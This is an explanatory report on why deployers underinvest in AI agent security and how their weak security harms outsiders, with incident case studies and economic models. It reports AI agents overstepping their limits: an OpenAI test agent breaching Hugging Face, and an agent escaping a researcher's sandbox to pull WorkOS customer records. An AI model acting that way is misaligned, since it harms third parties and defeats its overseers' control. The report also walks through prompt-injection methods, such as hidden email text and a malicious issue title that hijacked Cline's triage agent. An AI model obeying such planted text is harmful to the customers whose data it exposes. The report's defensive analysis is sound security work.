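# Underinvestment in AI agent security and the costs it imposes on others

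## What is an AI agent deployment, and who decides how secure it is?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text. When a buyer complains about a faulty kettle, a chatbot can explain the returns policy, while an agent can find the order, refund the buyer and write to confirm it. Companies now connect agents to their email, program code, customer records and payment systems, and each company decides for itself how well to secure its agents. If an attacker gains control of an agent, some of the damage can reach customers, business partners and strangers who had no part in that decision. Economists call this kind of cost to others an externality.

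The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Some definitions are based on independence. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, uses the term only for a model that directs its own steps instead of following a fixed script. For security, the tools a system can use matter more than its independence. A system that only writes text can already mislead its reader, and adding a payment tool lets it move money.

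### A support agent at work

Suppose an online kitchen appliance retailer sets up an agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and issues refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* separates tools that fetch information, such as a query to a customer database, from tools that change something, such as sending a message or updating a record. The retailer's agent needs both kinds.

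*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes what happens when such an agent runs. An ordinary program, the wrapper, sends the model the task and a list of the available tools with descriptions. If the model needs a tool, it replies with specially structured text that names one, here perhaps the customer lookup. The wrapper recognises that text, runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, without notifying anyone. This cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. The model only produces text, which other software uses to act on the database or the payment account.

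That arrangement lets the retailer intervene in several places. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards institute NIST, divides an agent into the model, the tools, the wrapper (which engineers call the harness) and the environment (the computer and network everything runs on). A deployment is all four parts together, used on one organisation's data with that organisation's access rights.

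### Who controls which choices

The retailer is the deployer. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) defines a deployer as an organisation that integrates, configures and operates an AI system, including its permissions, in a particular setting. It defines users as those who interact with the system without controlling its configuration. A customer who emails the retailer about a kettle is therefore a user, even if she doesn't know that software will read her email.

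The deployment also involves people who, unlike her, never interact with the agent. In Rescorla's medical example, a doctor's transcription software records a visit and the patient's data goes to the transcription company, with which the patient has no relationship. The retailer's equivalent is someone who bought a toaster two years ago and whose address is still in the database.

| Party | In the example | Security choices it controls |
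|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model and sells access to it | Training against hostile text; filters on what goes into and comes out of the model |
| Platform | The cloud service that runs the agent; the email and payment services it connects to | Which permissions exist and how finely they divide; default settings; which activity records are available |
| Connector maker | The software firm whose add-on links the agent to the customer database | How much access the connector requests; how it stores keys; when its code changes |
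| Deployer | The retailer | Which tools and records the agent gets; refund limits; permitted network connections; which actions wait for a person; which logs to keep and read |
| End user | The customer who writes in | What to disclose in the email |
| Outsider | Past customers, suppliers, strangers | None |

These choices depend on one another. A model provider can train its model to give the retailer's standing instructions priority over a sentence in a customer's email. But the provider cannot know that this retailer's refund tool will pay any account number it receives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular combination of tools, settings and surroundings. The article also argues that some protections belong with the model, because training it once not to reproduce sensitive data is more reliable than asking every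 downstream firm to build its own safeguard.

Access scopes are the limits written into a permission, and the retailer can choose only among those that the platform and the connector offer. Anthropic observes that an agent that reads email need not read all email, and one that makes payments need not be able to pay just anyone, but support for such fine divisions is uneven. If the payment service offers only full access or none, the retailer must either accept the danger of an agent that can pay anyone or use one that cannot make payments at all. A tool definition can also turn malicious after a customer has come to trust it, according to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), so the retailer cannot rely much on having inspected a connector at purchase if someone else hosts and updates it.

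According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single party controls this chain from end to end. But the deployer holds most of the controls that determine how bad a failure will be. Anthropic compares two agents that fall for the same trick. One is confined to a sealed environment with a few narrow tools, and the other has wide access to files and a store of passwords. The model fails in the same way in both cases, but the consequences differ enormously. As a model provider, Anthropic has an interest in shifting responsibility to deployers, but Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion. Rescorla advises planners to treat the model as if it were fully malicious and ask what the surrounding system would let it do.

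Many builders rely on weaker protections. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous written instructions, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risk, whereas older cloud services came with published documents that divided the tasks between provider and customer. For the retailer, a line in the agent's instructions asking it to refuse suspicious refunds is weaker than a limit inside the payment service, which applies regardless of what the model writes.

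### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose the agent receives a message about a broken blender. The sender has added text below the signature, in white letters on a white background, instructing the agent to look up the last fifty orders and send the names and addresses to an outside mailbox. If the agent complies, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads and getting the agent to follow it as if it were an instruction.

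The weakness lies in how language models take in text. Rescorla explains that the retailer's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one stream, and that the markers separating them do not reliably keep the model from confusing the two. For this reason, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Classical cases can be fixed, but the NCSC article argues that some risk of prompt injection will always remain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot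 tolerate the remaining risk.

That advice is hard to apply to a support desk. The Frontier Model Forum identifies three capabilities that are especially dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. One proposed defence is to deny any agent at least one of them, for instance by accepting mail only from trusted senders. The retailer's agent needs all three to do its job, which includes answering strangers. The retailer can still limit each capability. It can have the lookup tool return only the record that matches the sender's address, and have the mail tool reply only to that address. The blender email would then yield nothing about the other fifty buyers, unless the attacker had forged a real customer's address or taken over that customer's mailbox.

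Attackers can also steal an agent's credentials without tampering with the model. The agent opens the customer database with a delegated credential, a token or key that lets it act with the retailer's access rights. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that such credentials can be stolen when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Anyone who holds the token can query the database directly, and the activity may look like the trusted agent's.

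The same guidance contains a scenario similar to the retailer's. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information, and adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on permissions it checked at start-up, it can call sensitive account functions that should need fresh approval each time. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

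Security engineers call this a pivot, meaning that an attacker uses one compromised system to reach another. In the agencies' scenario the pivot stays inside the organisation, but it could also extend to other organisations. The retailer's agent writes from a genuine company address, so a supplier's staff, or the supplier's own agent, may trust a message from it that they would discard if it came from a stranger.

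### Which attacks the retailer prepares for

Before deciding how much protection to buy, a careful deployer draws up a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they can do and what they want. The retailer would probably start with fraudulent refunds. It would add theft of the customer list, which could bring complaints and lost sales, and perhaps a flood of junk messages that runs up its bill for using the AI model. This is a local threat model, which ranks the attacks worth defending against by the harm they would do to the retailer itself.

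Some attacks rank low on such a list because the retailer loses little from them, however much they harm others. If a violent former partner uses the agent to extract a customer's new address, the retailer loses one customer at most. If a criminal uses the agent's mailbox to defraud a supplier, the supplier loses the money. The six agencies recommend realistic threat modelling, and their guidance covers downstream use and risks to national security. But they ask an organisation at the outset to assess how such scenarios "might affect operations", and most firms will read that as their own operations.

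The threat model guides hardening, the measures a deployer takes to make an agent harder to misuse and to limit what a misused agent can reach. The retailer might restrict refunds to the card that paid for the order and require a person's approval above £100. Tang and Saadé describe a similar threshold for a financial agent, along with a complete log of its actions. The retailer could also give each agent its own short-lived token, block network connections to unfamiliar destinations and keep the logs where the agent cannot alter them. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would seem to rule out the retailer's project.

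Hardening costs money and makes an agent less convenient to use. Anthropic notes that much of the efficiency disappears if a person must approve every action, and that staff who face hundreds of requests start clicking through them. Its rule of thumb is that hardening should increase with what the agent can reach. That is sensible engineering, but an agent's reach differs from the harm it could do to its deployer. If the retailer's agent can email ten thousand strangers, it has a very long reach, but the retailer would bear little of the harm it could do.

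### Losses that fall on someone else

A security externality is the part of the expected loss from weak security that falls on parties other than the one who chose the level of security. Expected loss means the size of a harm weighted by how likely it is. (Rescorla uses "negative externalities" more broadly, for harmful effects outside the model itself, which can include harm to the agent's own user.)

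Many damaging breaches involve no externality. If an attacker persuades the agent to refund fake orders, the retailer loses the money. The loss may be severe, and the retailer may regret its security settings, but it chose those settings and bears the loss itself.

Some bad security decisions are simply mistakes rather than evidence of an externality. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cap on refunds would cost the retailer £500 to set up and save it £15,000 a year in expected fraud. A retailer that leaves out the cap has misjudged its own interest, and a consultant or a decent checklist could correct that. Now suppose that having staff check every unusual lookup and outgoing message would cost £20,000 a year, and would reduce the retailer's expected losses by £15,000 a year and other people's by £40,000. A retailer that declines this measure has made no error, because adopting it would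 lose the retailer £5,000 a year. Better information would not change its decision, even though the measure would make everyone taken together £35,000 a year better off.

Real cases will be less clear-cut. One poorly secured token can expose both the retailer's money and a stranger's address, and a firm may neglect it out of ignorance as well as indifference. Some losses to outsiders also come back to the firm. Customers who learn of a leak can shop elsewhere, and a retailer that compensates them in full bears that part of the loss itself. The supplier's defrauded clerk has less leverage, and a person whose old order is still in the database may never learn which company's agent leaked their address.

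Anthropic is fairly hopeful about the incentives because large companies and regulated industries demand security guarantees before they let agents near sensitive work, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to improve. The same submission says that the market for connectors and other tools currently rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly. Buyers can press suppliers to prevent losses that the buyers fear for themselves, but outsiders who might be harmed aren't customers and can't apply that pressure. Economists have built formal models of when private security spending falls short for this reason. If every deployer secures its AI agent sensibly for itself, that could be enough security overall if the losses to others are small, or if the deployers who could have prevented those losses bear enough of them.

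## How has one organisation's weakly secured agent harmed others?

Real companies have suffered the kind of loss that the invented kitchen retailer illustrates. In each of four incidents between August 2025 and July 2026, one organisation's weak security around an AI product or a service gave an attacker a way to reach others. The incidents differ in what the organisation left weak, how the harm reached others, who bore it and what the missing safeguard would have cost. Published cost figures are scarce, so the type of fix is often the only indication of what it would have cost.

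### Salesloft Drift: stolen keys to customers' records

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to find and follow up sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep records about their customers. The connection relied on an OAuth token, a delegated credential that lets one service act inside another without knowing the user's password. Drift's cloud environment held the tokens of many customers.

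CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports Salesloft's findings about the theft. An intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, from March 2025. Over the next few months the intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the group queried the Salesforce records of one company after another. It counted the records of each type, exported large volumes and searched the exports for more credentials, such as passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. The requests reached Salesforce through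 a connection that Drift's customers had approved, so the thieves did not need to trick the chat agent.

The theft potentially affected over 700 organisations, according to Google analyst Austin Larsen in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Tyler McLellan, also a Google analyst, says in the same article that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the group access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesforce spoke only of a "small number of customers", and Larsen's figure may include organisations that lost nothing. Cyber Daily's *Salesloft Drift hack dates back to a March compromise* (2025) names Cloudflare, Zscaler and SpyCloud among the companies hit. All three sell security services, so skill at protecting one's own systems evidently does little to protect data that a supplier can access.

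Drift's customers had to revoke keys, search their records for exposed secrets and investigate whether anyone had used them. These customers had chosen the product and could have asked how Salesloft stored its tokens, but the people and firms described in their records could not. Even the customers struggled to learn how far they were exposed. Salesloft first said the theft affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the group had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

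Salesloft bore some of the loss itself. It took Drift offline, Salesforce removed the product from its app marketplace, and an analyst told CyberScoop that the name was "totally tainted". The later harm to others is harder to establish. When the news broke in August 2025, Google's incident-response firm Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating.

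Salesloft did not explain how the intruder entered its GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment, so it is unclear which safeguard was missing. Plausible candidates include storing tokens separately from the application, replacing them often and raising an alarm when a connection starts exporting records in bulk. Each would have taken engineering time at Salesloft, but without them hundreds of other companies had to run their own investigations.

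### Context.ai and Vercel: from an office tool to a stranger's secrets

SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) describes Context.ai as a cloud platform that uses AI to automate business tasks. An employee of Vercel, which hosts other companies' web applications, had given the platform access to a Google work account.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the intrusion to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. In March the attacker used the stolen logins to enter Context.ai's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens of users of its self-service product, including the Vercel employee.

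Vercel (2026) describes the remaining steps in its bulletin. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Those systems held customers' environment variables, the settings that a hosted program reads when it runs. These variables often include the keys to the customer's database, payment service or email sender. The attacker listed the variables and decrypted those that customers had not marked as sensitive.

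Several parties had weak security. Context.ai's allowed an attacker to get from one infected computer to its users' tokens. The Vercel employee had given an outside tool so much access that anyone who stole that access could take over the whole account. Trend Micro observes that such access continues after a password change and that companies rarely review it. Vercel offered a setting that stopped anyone from reading a value after it was stored, but customers had to turn it on for each value. Trend Micro considers this default the most consequential weakness, and it determined what the attacker could read.

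The affected customers had chosen Vercel and had no direct relationship with Context.ai. Vercel first identified "a limited subset" of customers and later found a few more accounts. These customers had to replace every exposed key at the service that issued it, because a stolen key still works after its owner deletes the Vercel project. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform.

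One customer said on social media that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April about a leaked key, which the customer said had existed only on Vercel. The warning would have come nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, but this person is the only source for it. Trend Micro corrected its first analysis, which had overstated the damage. The attacker was present for about two months, not 22, and could read the secrets of particular teams rather than the whole platform. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel found no tampering with the software packages it publishes.

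The confirmed harm at Vercel was limited, but other companies may also have been affected. According to Vercel's bulletin, the compromise at Context.ai potentially reached hundreds of users across many organisations. Context.ai had noticed and stopped the intrusion into its cloud environment in March, but nobody identified the theft of the tokens until Vercel investigated. In the meantime, the stolen tokens continued to open other people's accounts.

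The most obvious safeguards seem to involve little effort or inconvenience. Vercel could have made the protective setting the default, though this would have inconvenienced developers who wanted to look up a value later. It could also have required an administrator's approval before staff connected outside applications to their work accounts, which would have taken some administrators' time and annoyed some employees. Vercel now lists "stronger defaults" among its improvements, although Trend Micro, writing two days after the disclosure, found that developers still had to protect each value themselves.

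### Cline: a hijacked agent and a tampered release

Cline is an open-source AI tool for writing software, with more than five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports that users post on GitHub. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by posting a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it. In *Clinejection*, Khan used a copy of the project to show that a report's title could lead the agent to run an attacker's program. This was a prompt injection, like the white text in the blender email.

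The agent's formal permissions allowed it to do little more than read the code, which was already public, and reply to reports. But GitHub keeps a store of reusable files to make automated jobs run faster, and the agent's job shared that store with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files there for the publishing job to use. That job held the tokens for releasing test versions, which also worked for official versions. A review of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this route.

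Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. After receiving no substantive reply, Khan published the finding on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which developers download software packages. The npm page that Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

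On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It remained the current version for about eight hours, during which developers and automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity. Probably fewer people were affected, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

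The altered version installed a second program, OpenClaw, without the user's consent. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the incident low severity. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also judged the overall impact low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline found no evidence that anyone had obtained user data, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Users still had to check their machines and remove OpenClaw.

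Users were lucky that the attacker did not use the same token to deliver password-stealing malware instead. Cline's partial clean-up also limited the harm, because the company had replaced the tokens for its code-editor extension, which has far more users than the command-line tool.

No one has proven that the person who published the altered version got the token by hijacking the agent. Khan found traces of interference in the nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the agent the most obvious way in but does not rule out others.

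Khan's proposed fixes would have taken little work. Cline could have limited the agent to reading files and using a few GitHub functions, published test versions under a separate identity, and stopped reusing stored files in release builds, which Khan says would have added a few minutes to each build. Cline itself would probably have benefited from all three changes, since a software maker depends on users trusting its updates. The weak design therefore looks more like the retailer's forgotten refund cap than a sensible decision that harmed others. The 39 days between Khan's first report and the repair are harder to classify, because a company has to pay someone to read security reports every week, including the many weeks when nothing important arrives. Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

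### The Modal customer: an open service as a launchpad

Modal rents out computing infrastructure for AI work. In July 2026, one of its customers was running an endpoint (an internet address where a program accepts requests) that compiled and ran any code sent to it, without requiring a login. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* confirms that an attacker used the endpoint to run code inside the customer's container, a closed-off area on Modal's machines.

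An AI agent that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent gained administrator rights in the container and used it throughout the campaign to issue commands, prepare its tools and send outgoing traffic. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first administrator command to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

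Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the theft of internal data and service credentials before the company knew whether the intrusion had affected customers. According to Dubach's account of the later findings, the agent accessed an internal database, a small set of code repositories, an object containing 136 keys and five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that users had received altered software, but it still had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, partly from logs recovered from the launchpad.

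By comparison, the Modal customer seems to have lost little. The attacker's code stayed inside that customer's own container, and Modal says it affected no other customers' work. Using a local threat model, the customer could have rated this service as low-risk, since it ran strangers' code by design and apparently guarded nothing of value. The customer's identity and actual reasoning are unknown. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the service to CyberGym, a project that tests the hacking skills of AI systems. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected this on 30 July, saying that an unknown third party had set up the service, labelled it CyberGym and exposed an endpoint that the original software does not provide.

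Only part of Hugging Face's loss can be traced to this customer. OpenAI was running the attacking agent, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own data-processing system let the agent in. The container had no privileged connection to Hugging Face, so another machine with internet access might have worked just as well. OpenAI reported that its agent had entered four accounts at outside services. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, explains that the agent used one as a relay and another to store data. If the customer had closed its endpoint, the agent might have looked for a different base, but the search would have taken time and might have exposed it.

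Modal's chief technology officer told Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters that its platform was not compromised. Modal has an interest in that conclusion, but Hugging Face's account is consistent with it. Modal also says that access without a login is never the default and that it supplies the controls to prevent it, so the customer must have chosen the open configuration. Adding a login would presumably have taken little work, but it would have defeated the purpose if the owner wanted strangers to use the service freely. Restricting the container's outgoing connections would have made it far less useful for attacking others while keeping the service open to the public.

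### How much of this is new?

AI's role differed widely across these incidents. At Cline, an attacker probably manipulated the agent itself. At Salesloft and Context.ai, attackers stole credentials held by an AI product, using methods that would have worked equally well against software without AI. The service on Modal ran any code it received, so the attack did not involve deceiving a model.

Much of the problem is older than AI agents, and so are many of the remedies. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the novelty of the Hugging Face intrusion to the attacker's speed and autonomy, and recommends familiar measures such as narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. Khan likewise finds that no component of the Cline attack was new. Khan attributes the danger to their combination, because an agent with broad tools gave any member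 of the public an easy way into a release process that had been harder for outsiders to reach.

Attackers can exploit ordinary automation in a similar way. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report on a September 2026 campaign in which someone posted at least 83 messages with hidden commands to 61 public code projects, mostly within 43 minutes. The targets were automated jobs that paste message text straight into a command, with no language model involved. The security firm Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. A programmer can fix such a job completely by changing how it handles the text, but the NCSC warned that prompt injection has no complete fix. The Cline attack combined prompt injection with older weaknesses that the company could have removed.

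Cline's experience did not prevent a similar weakness at OpenAI. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a prompt injection against the automated job that labelled bug reports for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers chained it with other weaknesses, including the shared store of files, to move towards the published Codex package. This was a demonstration, and no tampered release reached users, but it suggests that expertise in building language models offers limited protection against this kind of configuration error. According to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), criminals are also developing tools for planting instructions in material that agents read.

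An agent can also harm outsiders without anyone hijacking it. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) describes an October 2026 incident at WorkOS, which provides infrastructure for software developers. A researcher was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX when, by the researcher's account, the agent left its closed test environment and began interacting with WorkOS. It first gained access to an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk five days later. WorkOS accepts that the researcher meant no harm and acknowledges four gaps in its own security. It removed public access to the sales tool after tracing the queries. The researcher had deployed the agent, and their poor containment of it harmed WorkOS and its customers.

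These agents carried out the attacks themselves, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, whereas Cline's agent was a victim's tool that an attacker misused. Both kinds of failure can harm outsiders. But protecting a support agent from a hostile email requires different settings from confining an agent built to break into systems, and an ordinary retailer probably only has to worry about the first problem.

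### Four channels of harm

The incidents suggest four channels by which one organisation's weak security can hurt others. A single attack can use several of them.

| Channel | What happens to the outsider | What determines the reach | Seen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of delegated credentials | An attacker enters its accounts through a connection it had approved | How many accounts the weak organisation holds keys to, and how much each key opens | Drift; Context.ai and Vercel |
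| Tampered software | It installs an altered update from the genuine publisher | How many users install the update before someone withdraws it | Cline |
| Borrowed computing power | An attack arrives from an unrelated company's machine | How long the machine stays open and where it can connect | Modal customer |
| Loss of other people's data | Someone copies records that the organisation held about it or for it | How much data the organisation keeps within the attacker's reach | Drift; Vercel; WorkOS |

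One channel of harm can also lead to another. In the Drift case, the thieves used delegated credentials to reach customer records, then searched those records for more credentials. Revoking the tokens on 20 August 2025 closed the connection immediately but did not recover the records already copied. Similarly, Cline could withdraw its tampered release within hours, but each user who had installed it still had to clean up.

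An attacker's use of an agent's computing power is the easiest channel of harm to overlook. Any agent that can run code and reach the internet may be useful to someone attacking a third party, even if it has no sensitive data or powerful permissions. A company that audits the agent for only those two things may reasonably conclude that it can do little damage. For example, the kitchen retailer could remove every customer record from a test system, and an attacker could still use the machine to attack others.

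Public accounts of these incidents give numbers of organisations, downloads and keys, but rarely estimate the losses in money. They also cover only incidents that someone detected and chose to disclose. They show that such harm occurs and how it spreads, but not how often it occurs or whether others typically lose more than the deployer.

The victims' power to demand better security also varied with their relationship to the weakly secured organisation. Drift's customers had a contract with Salesloft and could take their business elsewhere. Vercel's customers could complain to Vercel, but had no dealings with Context.ai, where the breach began. Cline's users relied on an open-source tool and could stop updating it if they lost confidence in its maker. Hugging Face had no such leverage over the Modal customer, and before the attack it had no reason to know that the customer's endpoint was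 open.

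## Why would a sensible deployer spend too little on security?

A company drawing up a threat model usually considers what an attacker could do to it, but seldom how an attacker could use its systems to harm others. A Modal customer who considered only the risk to itself had little reason to add a login to the service that became a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Risks that never reach the list

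Many firms keep a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong with an estimate of how likely and costly each one is. A register for the kitchen retailer's support agent might look like this, with invented figures.

| What the attacker does | Chance in a year | Retailer's expected loss | Other people's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks the agent into paying fake refunds | 20% | £10,000 | £0 |
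| Copies the customer list | 5% | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| Uses the agent's mailbox to defraud suppliers | 5% | £200 | £10,000 |
| Attacks other companies from the agent's machine | 4% | £40 | £12,000 |

If the retailer reviews only the risks that would cost it more than £1,000 a year, it will work on the refunds and the customer list and never discuss the mailbox or the machine, although all four attacks do roughly the same total harm. Leaving a risk off the register is worse than ranking it last, because a low-ranked risk still belongs to somebody, who may notice that an afternoon's work would remove most of it. Here the retailer could cheaply cap the number of messages the agent sends to new addresses and block the network connections the agent doesn't need, but nobody at the retailer is looking for these fixes.

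Firms rarely publish their registers, so it is hard to tell how common this is. *Owner-Harm* (2026) formally defines harm from the same perspective. An agent harms its owner, the organisation that deploys it, if its actions leave the owner worse off by the owner's own measure. The definition covers prompt injection, but it excludes a fraud that costs a supplier £200,000 and leaves the retailer no worse off. The paper presents harm to the owner as a neglected problem in AI safety, not as a full list of what can go wrong. It also describes the owner as the party accountable for the agent's actions. If deployers had to pay for all the harm their agents did to others, a list of threats to the deployer would also include the threats to everyone else.

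Owners of ordinary devices can overlook the same kind of risk. In 2016 criminals took over internet-connected devices that still had their factory passwords and used them to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic. Twitter, Netflix and other sites were hard to reach for much of a day. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) uses this attack, known as Mirai, to illustrate how attackers can use one party's poorly secured devices to harm another. The devices presumably kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice.

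### How much protection a firm's own losses justify

Economists have a standard method for working out how much a firm should spend on security. Gordon and Loeb set it out in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Their model concerns one firm and one set of information, such as a customer database, and it has four ingredients:

- L is the loss if a breach happens.
- v is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra on protection.
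- z is the amount the firm spends.
- S(z, v) is the breach function, which gives the probability of a breach that remains after the firm has spent z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the probability of a breach, but that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Economists call this the first-order condition. If S′(z) is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises, the condition is:

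−S′(z) × L = 1

For two broad families of breach function, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend on security never exceeds (1/e)vL, or about 37% of the expected loss without protection. A firm that expects to lose $256,000 should therefore spend at most about $94,000 on preventing it. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 article by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended this result to many other breach functions, while Willemson and Hausken showed that it can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

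### Adding other people's losses

In the original model, L covers only what the firm itself loses. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added everyone else in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). L remains the private loss, and the external loss is the harm that the same breach does to other parties. The ratio of external to private loss is γ (gamma), so the total loss is (1 + γ)L. The best amount of spending for everyone taken together satisfies a new condition, and the upper limit on it rises in proportion:

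−S′(z) × (1 + γ)L = 1

z ≤ (1/e)(1 + γ)vL

When a firm spends the amount on security that is best for itself, the last dollar it spends saves it one dollar and saves other people γ dollars. If γ is 1, the next dollar would save almost two dollars in total, but slightly less than one of those would go to the firm, so the firm is right to stop.

In the example that Gordon and colleagues work through, v is 0.64 and the private loss is $400,000. Their results follow from a breach function of v/(1 + z/100,000). The firm's best choice is to spend $60,000, which lowers the probability of a breach from 64% to 40%. If other people would also lose $400,000, the best amount for everyone is $126,274, which lowers the probability to 28%. The firm therefore spends 52% less than it should. (The article's running text contains a misprint in one of the figures, but its table is correct.)

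If the firm spent the larger amount, it would pay another $66,274 and avoid only $46,863 in expected losses, leaving it $19,411 worse off. Other people would also avoid $46,863 in expected losses and would pay nothing.

With the same breach function, a firm whose private loss was $150,000 instead of $400,000 would spend nothing, because its first dollar of protection would save it only 96 cents. If others stood to lose another $150,000, the firm should spend $38,564 once everyone's losses are counted. This is the same problem as the missing lines in the retailer's register, where the private loss was too small to justify even a cheap measure.

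The size of γ depends on what counts as an external loss. Farrow's *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* separates harm that third parties suffer involuntarily from effects that reach them through market prices. The hours a third party spends restoring a stolen identity clearly belong in γ. Other effects are harder to classify. After the breach at Equifax, which keeps records of people's borrowing, the Council of Economic Advisers found that shares in its rivals TransUnion and Experian fell by over 18% relative to the market in seven trading days. The council attributes the fall partly to consumers freezing their credit at all three firms and partly to fear of new regulation. Some of that loss was a real cost to outsiders, and some may only have moved money from one party to another.

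In the model, the threat from attackers is also fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds an attacker who invests in overcoming the defences, which raises the amount the defender should spend. Other firms' security is fixed too, although *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that one firm's poor security can raise another's risk. Economists still use the model's mathematics despite these simplifications. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies a formula identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's to safety spending by model providers and the firms that build on their models.

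### Choosing how widely to deploy

Gordon and Loeb's firm cannot change how exposed it is, except by buying protection. A deployer also decides how much work to give its agents, and each mailbox or database it connects creates another way in. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that makes both decisions together. The firm chooses a level of AI deployment, α, and an amount of defence, d, to maximise its profit:

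(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

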